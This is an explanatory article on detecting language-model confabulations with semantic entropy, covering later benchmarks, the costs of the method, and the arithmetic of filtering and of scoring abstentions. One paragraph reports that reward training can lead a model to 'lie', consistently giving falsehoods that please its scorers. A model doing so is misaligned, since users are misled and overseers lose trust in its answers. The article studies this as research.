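# Can detecting confabulations make language model outputs safer, and what errors remain after filtering?

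## What a confabulation is, and which other errors look like it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is false and just as fluent, such as invented court precedents, false claims in news articles, and wrong answers to medical questions. People usually call these falsehoods *hallucinations*. A *confabulation*, in the sense most relevant here, is a hallucination in which the model gives a wrong answer more or less by chance, and the answer may well change if someone asks the same question again.

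Because such answers change, software can detect many of them without knowing the right answer, by asking the question several times and measuring how much the replies disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed a working method from this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). A system that uses the method can hold back the doubtful answers. How much safer that makes the system depends on how many wrong answers stay the same when the question is repeated, and on how much harm a wrong answer does to the person who relies on it.

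### How a model draws an answer

A language model has no store of finished answers. It works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a question and whatever part of the answer already exists, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

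P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

An answer drawn this way is called a *sample*. The computer draws it using random numbers, which it generates by a fixed rule from a starting number called the *seed*. A different seed can lead to a different answer. The seed carries no information about the question, and chatbot users seldom see or set it.

*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. Close to zero, the most likely token is drawn almost every time. Suppose a model gives one letter a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. At temperature 1 the first letter comes up six times in ten; at 0.1 it comes up about 98 times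 in a hundred. Lowering the temperature adds no information, so if the first letter were wrong, the model would give the wrong answer more consistently. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sampled answers at temperature 1 to see how widely they varied, and one more at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, which they marked right or wrong.

### Wrong and arbitrary

Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it is "sensitive to irrelevant details such as random seed". Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", which is about a cancer drug. Given identical instructions each time, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS, and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, which is a different mutation and wrong. In its blog post on the paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language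 models using semantic entropy*, the research group OATML suggests asking again with another seed to see whether the answer changes.

When the model answers G12C, it has not confabulated, because the answer is right, though only by luck. A detector that measures only how much the sampled answers vary cannot distinguish the lucky runs from the unlucky ones, because that variation is a property of the question as put to that model. A filter built on this detector will withhold both the right and the wrong answers.

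Some confabulated answers differ by much more than a single letter. When Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, what the protein STARD10 does, it gave a different answer on nearly every run. Its answers included regulating a growth pathway, shaping the cell's skeleton during migration, and inhibiting an enzyme in meiosis. The reference answer is that STARD10 transfers lipids, and one sample, about lipid metabolism, came close.

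The *Nature* paper doesn't specify how often a wrong answer can recur and still count as arbitrary. G12D might come up once in fifty runs or forty-nine times, and the definition sets no threshold between the two. The experiments also don't separate confabulations from other wrong answers; they test whether the uncertainty score predicts wrong answers of any sort. The claim that confabulations make up a large part of all errors is based on a comparison with a detector trained on examples of right and wrong answers. That detector can in principle catch every kind of error, yet it did worse than the uncertainty score, which responds only to arbitrary ones. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because the trained detector may have been a weak one, and most of it comes from models released in 2023.

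### Errors that come out the same every time

A false answer can look exactly like a confabulation but have a different cause. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish several such causes and say that their method does not address them.

The model may have learned something false. If its training text repeats a common misconception, the model will probably repeat it too, whatever the random seed. Faulty reasoning can also be consistent. A model that has learned to set up a certain kind of calculation wrongly will tend to do so on every run.

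Sound training can also fail to carry over to a new setting. For example, a model that learned about drug doses from text on adult patients might apply the adult rule to a small child and return the same wrong dose each time.

Training with rewards can also make a model give the same false answer repeatedly. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by scoring its answers and adjusting it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If a falsehood scores well, perhaps because it pleases the person scoring, training will make it more likely, and repeated samples are then likely to agree on it. Farquhar and colleagues describe such a model as one that "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and OATML speaks of "deliberate" deception. Both put the word in quotation marks, and the explanation doesn't depend on whether a model can intend anything.

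Asking the question again exposes a confabulation, and the system can then decline to answer, warn the user or look the matter up. With a learned misconception, ten samples may all contain the same mistake. Somebody has to correct the training data, or the system has to compare the answer with *external evidence*, meaning information from outside the model, such as a document or a database. The dosing model needs a trial on children's cases before anyone uses it for children. The developers of a model that learned to please its scorers need a different way of scoring. Asking again doesn't show which of these repairs is needed, because a stable wrong answer looks equally stable whichever cause produced it. Sebastian Farquhar, the paper's first author, said in the University of Oxford's press release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial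 intelligence*, that the method will not catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic".

### Rival uses of the word

Researchers have never agreed on what "hallucination" covers. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers on text models with the word in their titles, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 40% of the papers, "hallucination" meant any factual error; in 35%, only errors stated with confidence; in 21%, output that departs from a given source; and in 4%, output that contradicts itself. "Confabulation" now has at least three meanings too.

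The broadest definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI. Its profile for generative AI, part of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), uses "confabulation" for false content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users. The term also covers output that strays from the prompt or contradicts something the system wrote earlier in the same context. An error counts whether or not it would recur. This definition suits a list of risks because it is based on the effect on the reader. For example, a doctor who acts on a false summary of a patient's record may give the wrong treatment, even if a second run would have produced a true one.

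Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in the opposite way, although their preprint, like the *Nature* paper, comes largely from Oxford and has Yarin Gal as an author. They reserve the word for cases where a model answers a question wrongly, without expressing doubt, under every condition they try: the original wording, paraphrases, altered instructions and different sampling settings. If any condition brings out the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*, a term from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. If no condition brings out the right answer but the model expresses doubt under at least one, they record expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as a hallucination.

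Under this scheme, the sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because the model sometimes answers correctly. The table compares how the three uses of the term apply to a wrong answer that the model states without sign of doubt.

| How the wrong answer behaves | Farquhar and colleagues | NIST | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on some runs, wrong on others (sotorasib) | Confabulation | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
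| A different wrong answer on each run, never right under any wording | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer on each run, but right when somebody rewords the question | Not by the ask-again test | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| The same wrong answer under every wording | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |

Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation when the model never gets the answer right. In medicine, the word means false statements that fill a gap in memory, and a model that is never right about something plausibly has such a gap. They also want the label to indicate how to fix the error, since a missing fact has to come from outside the model, while a misapplied one may need only a better prompt. The 2024 paper attributes what it calls confabulations to a lack of knowledge, but Kim and colleagues take an occasional right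 answer to show that the model has the knowledge and applies it unevenly.

That inference seems shaky for a case like sotorasib. A model guessing between two letters will soon pick the right one, and every extra rewording gives it another chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the conditions tested, and that further tests can only move questions out of the confabulation class.

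From here on, "confabulation" has the 2024 sense of a wrong answer that is arbitrary and changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A *consistent error* is a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same across repeated samples. "Hallucination" still refers loosely to any false or unsupported output, whatever its cause.

### Accuracy, reliability and safety

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. NIST's general framework takes its definitions of reliability and safety from an international standard. An item is *reliable* if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A system is *safe* if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

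Systems with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures for *agents*, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks such as changing code or managing a database. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take the share p of successful runs, compute (2p − 1)² and average over tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed on 50% of runs. One succeeds every time on half the tasks and fails every time on the other half, which gives it a consistency of 1. The other succeeds on half the runs of every task and gets 0. The first is far easier to work with once its users have found out which tasks it can do, but the average success rate doesn't show this difference. Consistency is still only one part of reliability, because an agent that fails a task on every run also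 gets the maximum score for that task.

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Although two benchmarks are limited evidence, the result suggests that reliability does not necessarily improve as much as accuracy.

Safety depends on the consequences of what a system does. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a constraint by the average severity when it does, on a scale where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a grave one counts 1. An agent with minor violations on 10% of tasks has a risk of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. An agent with grave violations on 4% of tasks has a risk of 0.04, so it is more dangerous even though it breaks constraints less than half as often. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability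 score, because an average would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. An accurate and dependable system can still do harm if it gives correct help with something dangerous.

A *filter* is a rule that withholds, flags or reroutes an answer when its uncertainty score passes a threshold. *Abstention* means declining to answer, whether the model or a filter does so. *Coverage* is the share of questions that still get an answer, and *selective accuracy* is the share of released answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions and gets 80 right. Of its 20 errors, 15 are confabulations and 5 are consistent errors. An unusually good filter withholds all 15 confabulations, along with 5 correct answers that looked uncertain. Coverage falls to 80%, and selective accuracy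 rises from 80% to about 94%. The filter has prevented harm if a dangerous answer was among the 15 confabulations, but not if it was among the 5 consistent errors, which still reach the user.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An AUROC of 0.8 means that the detector ranks four out of five such pairs correctly. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging an answer, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but it counts a wrong launch date for a television service as heavily as a wrong dose.

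## How repeated sampling produces an uncertainty score

In information theory, entropy measures how widely probability spreads over possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it rises as more outcomes become about equally likely. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the meanings of a model's answers, so answers with the same meaning count as one outcome even if their wording differs.

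Differences in wording can greatly increase the entropy of a model's answers. Suppose a model has to name the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.2, "France's capital is Paris" with 0.1 and "Lyon" with 0.2. If each wording counts separately, the entropy is 1.22. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves two outcomes, Paris at 0.8 and Lyon at 0.2, and the entropy falls to 0.50. More than half of the original entropy therefore comes from different phrasings of the same answer, which don't affect whether it is right.

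### From ten answers to one number

Farquhar and colleagues first draw ten answers from one model with one prompt, changing only the random seed and leaving out very unlikely tokens.

Next, the researchers group the answers by meaning. One sentence *entails* another if the other must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" alone isn't a claim, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". To check entailment, the researchers give another language model, GPT-3.5, the question and two answers, and have it reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none match.

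The probability of a group, P(c), is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it. There is a complication, because the probability of an answer shrinks with its length. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. To stop long answers from distorting the score, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens, which gives both answers a value of 0.9. They say that this correction has some success in practice but little theoretical justification. The corrected values can add up to more than one, so the software divides each group's value by the total. The score is then

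SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

where the sum runs over all the groups.

Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, and OpenAI did not reveal them for GPT-4 when the researchers ran their experiments. They therefore devised a *discrete* version, which only counts answers: P(c) is the share of the samples that fall into group c. Suppose that someone asks ten times for the target of sotorasib, and six answers mean KRAS G12C, three mean KRAS G12D and one names a different protein. The score is

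SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a probability of 1, so the score is 0 because ln 1 = 0. If all ten differ, the score is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The formula ignores which group is right, so the score would still be 0.90 if the six answers were wrong and the three were right. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performed about as well as the full one.

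### Scoring a longer text

A paragraph can be right about some claims and wrong about others. Sampling the whole paragraph again doesn't help much, because a difference in order can look like uncertainty about the facts. For example, a model that writes a biography twice may mention the person's family first in one version and their profession first in the other.

Farquhar and colleagues use a language model to split the text into separate factual claims. For each claim, that model writes six questions that the claim might answer. If a biography gives a birthplace, one question might be "Where was she born?" The original model then answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. For each question, the software computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim. If more than half of the answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not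 available", the question gets the maximum score instead. The software then averages the scores over the six questions.

The researchers tested this procedure on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. They marked 45 of the biographies' 150 claims false by hand. Semantic entropy separated false claims from true ones better than two simpler methods, one of which asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Most of the procedure's errors came from poorly targeted questions. Each claim requires 18 new answers and each one-paragraph biography contains about seven claims, so checking one biography takes well over a hundred extra calls to the model. The test was small and covered only one model and one kind of text.

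### The results of 2024

The main experiments used six open models released in 2023, from the Llama 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct families. The models answered questions from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and simple arithmetic. The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of these datasets because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. GPT-4 marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

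Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 pairs of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the wording alone. P(True), a method that shows the model its own sampled answers and measures the probability that it labels its main answer "True", scored 0.698. The detector trained on right and wrong answers scored 0.687. It was a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The probe did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

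Farquhar and colleagues call these figures a lower bound on how well the score detects confabulations, because the wrong answers in the experiments included consistent errors. AUROC over a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROC for each kind. Suppose three quarters of the errors are confabulations, on which the score achieves 0.9, and one quarter are consistent errors, on which it achieves 0.4 because stable wrong answers get lower uncertainty scores than many right ones. The overall figure is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775, which understates how well the score detects confabulations. The argument seems sound as long as the AUROC is lower for consistent errors, but we can't tell from it how much higher the figure for confabulations alone would be. For a user who wants to avoid wrong answers of every kind, 0.790 is still the relevant figure.

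### Comparisons on newer models

Semantic entropy has done much worse in a recent independent test. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, computer code and tool use. The full comparison covered four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Semantic entropy ranked between 13th and 16th out of 17 on each model, counting two versions of one detector. The table shows its average AUROC and that of some competitors.

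| Detector | What it needs besides the answer | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Five more answers, token probabilities | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Word-level entropy | Five more answers, token probabilities | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | One more question to the model | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
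| MIND | Activations, labelled examples | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

*Perplexity* measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer were, on average, according to the model that wrote it. *Self-evaluation* prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct. It resembles P(True). In 2024, P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might become more competitive on very capable models. MIND is a probe that Li and colleagues trained on labelled answers from the same dataset they tested it on, so its lead is little evidence of how well it would handle new kinds of questions, on which the 2024 probe did badly. But perplexity and self-evaluation, like semantic entropy, need no training, and they beat semantic entropy on all four models.

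The result for word-level entropy is the most surprising because it reverses the main finding of 2024. Li and colleagues gave both methods the same five samples, so the small number of samples cannot explain the gap. However, their grouping and weighting differ from those used in 2024. They grouped answers with an older and smaller entailment model than GPT-3.5, partly because another candidate did not run on their system. They also turned each answer's log-probability directly into a weight, and they describe no correction for length. An answer whose log-probability is 5 higher than another's therefore gets about 150 times the weight. Gaps of that size can easily arise between long answers, and a single sample would then dominate the score, whatever the other four meant.

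The results by dataset fit this suspicion. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions that Farquhar and colleagues also used, semantic entropy scored between 0.71 and 0.79. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solved step by step, it scored between 0.50 and 0.55, close to guessing. Word-level entropy scored between 0.66 and 0.76 on the same GSM8K samples. But word-level entropy also did better on TriviaQA with all four models, so long answers are not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also tested a much larger Llama model on seven of the datasets, where semantic entropy scored between 0.57 and 0.73.

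In a smaller comparison, semantic entropy scored closer to other methods. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to predict which mathematics problems a model can solve, so that a system can pass the rest to a stronger model. The measure was macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the solvable and unsolvable problems. On Qwen3-4B, with five answers per problem, semantic entropy scored 0.75 and *self-consistency*, which checks how far the sampled solutions agree on the final result, scored 0.78. The probability of the least likely token in a single answer scored 0.76. Yang and colleagues also trained a version of the model to judge its own ability before attempting a problem, and it scored 0.80.

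Their test is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy. A problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right, so a model could "solve" it with four different wrong answers and one right one. Semantic entropy would rate that problem as highly uncertain, which is a sensible warning to anyone who sees only one answer.

These comparisons show that semantic entropy's 2024 lead was not robust, but they don't refute the idea behind it, because the OpenHalDet implementation differs from the original in several ways. A developer who copies the formula but changes the entailment model or the weighting may get a worse detector than the token probabilities of a single answer, which require almost no extra computation.

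### When the grouping goes wrong

The grouping can fail even with the original software. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although the samples were compatible and the reference answer required only the year.

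For the biographies, the researchers used a looser rule that groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", but also with "5 May 1998", so a vague answer could be grouped with either of two dates that cannot both be right.

The score is too low when the software treats answers with different meanings as the same. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The difference matters here because the central nervous system also includes the spinal cord. They recommend looking through real examples from a product before using the method in it.

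Some questions have several right answers. If a model is asked to name a French city, ten samples might include Lyon, Nice and Lille, and the uncertainty score would be high even though every answer is correct. Researchers distinguish between uncertainty caused by missing information and variation inherent in the question. Semantic entropy measures both together, and Farquhar and colleagues say that separating them would be a useful extension.

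### Less varied answers and longer ones

Repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty only when the answers vary. Training with rewards, which is part of what developers call *post-training*, could reduce that variation without making the answers more accurate. The effect on the samples would be similar to lowering the temperature. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 before post-training and 0.95 after it. The chance that ten samples all contain this answer, which would make the score zero, would rise from about 0.6% to about 60%. The error would still be arbitrary in principle, but ten samples would usually not show this.

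It is unclear how much post-training has reduced the variety of current models' answers. A direct test would measure semantic entropy on the same questions before and after post-training. Farquhar and colleagues report in their blog post that the method worked on models with and without instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, but those models date from 2023. Li and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. Their low scores could reflect a loss of variety, poor grouping, or more errors that never varied in the first place.

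Models that reason step by step present another difficulty because every sample is long. In *SelfCheck-Eval*, Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026) point out that the only mathematics in the 2024 experiments was a set of elementary word problems. In harder mathematics, two solutions may share most of their steps and differ only in the last one, so a program that compares whole texts may judge them equivalent although their results conflict. The program may also put two solutions in separate groups when they reach the same result by quite different methods.

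Muhammed and colleagues tested other detectors that compare samples. They had GPT-4o solve each of 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, five times. The detectors were good at flagging wrong solutions but poor at recognising right ones. Flagging wrong solutions is not hard on this dataset, since human annotators found only 137 of the 998 solutions they checked fully accurate. A detector that flagged everything would be right 86% of the time. The failure to recognise right solutions matters more in practice, because a filter built on these detectors would withhold many of the few solutions that users could rely on.

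One remedy is to extract the final result from each solution and group only those results, as self-consistency does. This works when the result is a number or a short phrase, but it is harder to apply to an essay or a plan, which has no single final result. It also leaves the reasoning unchecked and doesn't shorten the samples. If a model writes 5,000 tokens before it answers, ten samples total 50,000 tokens for one question.

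### What the score costs, and how to make it cheaper

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer. Their experiments used ten samples, but they write that about five are plenty. The rest of the computation goes to comparing the answers. The software compares nine pairs if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ, checking each pair for entailment in both directions.

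In measurements by Li and colleagues, sampling the answers took far longer than grouping them by meaning. Scoring up to 100 questions with semantic entropy took an average of 444 seconds on one graphics processor. Word-level entropy, which needs the same five samples but no grouping, took 435 seconds. Perplexity took only 4.5 seconds because it reuses the token probabilities of an answer the model has already written. The slower check also caught fewer errors on these models. If it had caught more, a few extra seconds per answer would have been worthwhile for a question about a drug dose, though perhaps not for a trivia game.

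One way to save samples is to make better use of each one. The discrete version treats a handful of answers as if they showed the model's true distribution, so three answers that agree give a score of zero, just as ten do. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, replace the simple count with a Bayesian estimate. It starts from a broad range of possible distributions over meanings, called the prior, and narrows the range with each sample. Let cⱼ be the number of samples with meaning j, N the number of samples, K the number of possible meanings, and α a number that sets the strength of the prior. The expected entropy is then

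E[h] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σⱼ [(α + cⱼ) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function that grows roughly like a logarithm. Take a question with two possible meanings and set α to 1. Three answers that agree give an expected entropy of 0.42 nats, and ten that agree give 0.25. The estimate falls as evidence accumulates, whereas the simple count is zero in both cases.

Ciosek and colleagues also use the token probabilities. If a sampled answer has a probability of 0.9, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9, because other wordings can only add to it. If there are only two possible meanings, the entropy cannot exceed 0.33 nats. Their method can therefore be useful even with one sample, when counting alone would be useless because one sample always forms one group. In practice the number of possible meanings is unknown, so the method estimates it from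 a small set of training questions.

The method can also adjust the number of samples to each question. After each answer, it computes the uncertainty of its estimate and stops once that falls below a chosen level. An easy question may need two or three samples, and a hard one many more. Ciosek and colleagues matched the AUROC of the original method with 41% fewer samples on average across their datasets, or about six instead of ten. They take the grouping of answers as given, so a mistake such as the one about BSkyB would also affect the estimate made from fewer samples.

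Semantic entropy probes need no extra samples once they are trained. Jannik Kossen, who also worked on the *Nature* paper, and colleagues proposed them in 2024. Developers first compute semantic entropy for a set of training questions and label each question high or low. They then train a probe to predict that label from the model's activations for a single answer. The labels come from the sampling, so nobody has to mark the answers right or wrong. The model answers a new question only once, and running the probe on the activations takes less than a millisecond in the measurements by Li and colleagues. This requires access to the model's activations, which a company renting a closed model over the internet doesn't have.

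In the OpenHalDet comparison, the semantic entropy probe beat semantic entropy on all four models, with average AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.78. However, Li and colleagues trained this probe to predict whether an answer was wrong, not whether its semantic entropy was high. Their result is evidence that activations contain information about errors, but it doesn't show how well a probe can imitate the sampling method. A probe that imitated semantic entropy perfectly would give a low score to any wrong answer that the model repeats every time. A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong could in principle learn to flag these errors if its training examples included such errors.

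## What withholding uncertain answers does to accuracy and to harm

A developer who wants to filter answers has to choose a threshold for the uncertainty score. A stricter threshold withholds more wrong answers but also more right ones. Where to set it depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with a missing one.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose a system draws ten samples for each question and withholds any answer whose semantic entropy is above 0.4 nats. The user gets an answer if nine samples agree and one differs, which gives an entropy of 0.33, but not if two differ, which gives at least 0.50. The system would also withhold its answer to the sotorasib question, where the entropy was 0.90, but would give it if the threshold were 1.

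Every threshold gives one value for coverage and one for selective accuracy. Plotting these pairs produces a curve, and if the score is useful, accuracy climbs as coverage falls. Farquhar and colleagues call the accuracy on the remaining questions *rejection accuracy* and summarise the curve by the area under it, the AURAC. If the score is pure noise, the system withholds answers at random, so accuracy stays at the model's ordinary level, a, and the area is also a. With a perfect score, the system would withhold all the wrong answers first. Accuracy at coverage c would then be a/c until it reached 1, and the area would be

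a + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a(1 − ln a)

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the AURAC is 0.70 with a random uncertainty score and 0.95 with a perfect one. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 0.90 even with a random score. The AURAC is therefore useful for comparing detectors only on the same model and questions. It also averages over thresholds that hardly any product would use, such as one that leaves 5% of questions answered, and the best detector can change with the threshold. In the biography test, semantic entropy had the best rejection accuracy only until the filter had rejected 20% of the claims.

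### A thousand answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 1,000 questions, and a filter withholds the answers with high uncertainty scores.

| | All answers | Withheld | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 70 | 630 |
| Confabulations | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Consistent errors | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 235 | 765 |

The filter releases 765 of 1,000 answers (76.5% coverage), of which 135 are wrong. Selective accuracy, the share of released answers that are correct, is therefore 82.4%, up from 70% without filtering. The number of errors that reach users falls by 55%, from 300 to 135. Consistent errors rise from a third of all errors before filtering to 70% of those that remain.

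A better detector of confabulations could raise accuracy only by a limited amount. Suppose a score separated all 200 confabulations from the other answers but could not distinguish consistent errors from right answers. Withholding the 200 would raise accuracy to 700/800, or 87.5%, and withholding more answers would not raise it further. If the consistent errors had lower uncertainty scores than many right answers, a stricter threshold would lower accuracy.

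So far, every error has counted equally. Suppose that a confabulation does one unit of harm and a consistent error does ten. Total harm is then 200 × 1 + 100 × 10 = 1,200 units before filtering and 40 × 1 + 95 × 10 = 990 after it, so filtering cuts errors by 55% but harm by only 17.5%. These weights are illustrative, and with the opposite weights harm would fall by 76%. A consistent error may well do more damage, because everyone who asks about a drug dose gets the same wrong answer, including a careful user who asks twice. But a model that always gives the wrong birthplace for a film star does little harm, so the right weight depends mainly on the subject.

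With these weights, the average released answer causes 1.29 units of harm (990/765), up from 1.20 without the filter. Total harm falls only because the system answers fewer questions. If users noticed the improved accuracy and asked about 1,307 questions, enough to get 1,000 answers again, total harm would be about 1,294 units, more than without the filter.

Withholding answers can also cause harm, because people who get no answer may wait, guess or turn to a worse source. The filter withholds 70 right answers along with 165 wrong ones. A system can reduce this harm by passing the question to a stronger model, as Yang and colleagues do.

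### When a model should abstain

Let a right answer score 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer is right with probability p, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is more than zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Calling that threshold t and solving for the penalty gives

L = t/(1 − t)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that benchmarks penalise errors in this way and state t in the question. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The preprint prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.)

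Most benchmarks count only right answers, which makes L zero, so even an unlikely guess is worth making. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose and adjust their models partly by these scores, so they can end up favoring a model that guesses over one that says "I don't know".

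Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that after this stage, a model makes false statements at least roughly twice as often as it errs at the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, no pattern helps with either task. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match those of its training text. A finished product could still avoid these errors by answering from a database and otherwise saying "I don't know".

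OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and illustrates how much an accuracy score can leave out. The last row applies a penalty of 1 to the published figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions at a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

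o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers as the more cautious model. Any penalty above about 0.04 per wrong answer reverses the ranking. But at a penalty of 1, the more cautious model also scores below zero, so it would have scored higher by answering nothing. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison doesn't prove that scoring rules caused the difference.

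With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the 1,000 hypothetical answers score −200 without the filter and +225 with it. With a penalty of 9, the filtered system scores −585, which is worse than answering nothing. Even a perfect confabulation detector would lose points at that penalty, because 87.5% of the answers it released would be correct and the system needs 90% to break even. When errors are very harmful, agreement between samples is therefore not a sufficient reason to answer unless consistent errors are rare.

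The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, that a made-up meaning for an acronym is less harmful than a false capacity limit for a lift. In their 2025 preprint, they call penalties that match real-world harm ideal but impractical, because harm depends on the application and the user. Their scheme also gives every wrong answer to a question the same penalty, so a lift limit that is slightly too low is penalized as much as one that is far too high.

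### A consistency filter on four large models

The *Nature* version includes a test of a very simple filter. The model answers each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. The system releases the first answer if they are and abstains otherwise. For each model, Kalai and colleagues report accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Subtracting the score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. One can then calculate coverage and selective accuracy to within a point or two because of rounding.

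| Model | Coverage, without and with filter | Selective accuracy, without and with filter | Questions answered wrongly, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99%, 70% | 72%, 87% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 93%, 56% | 53%, 75% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 96%, 51% | 51%, 71% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67%, 54% | 55%, 63% | 30%, 20% |

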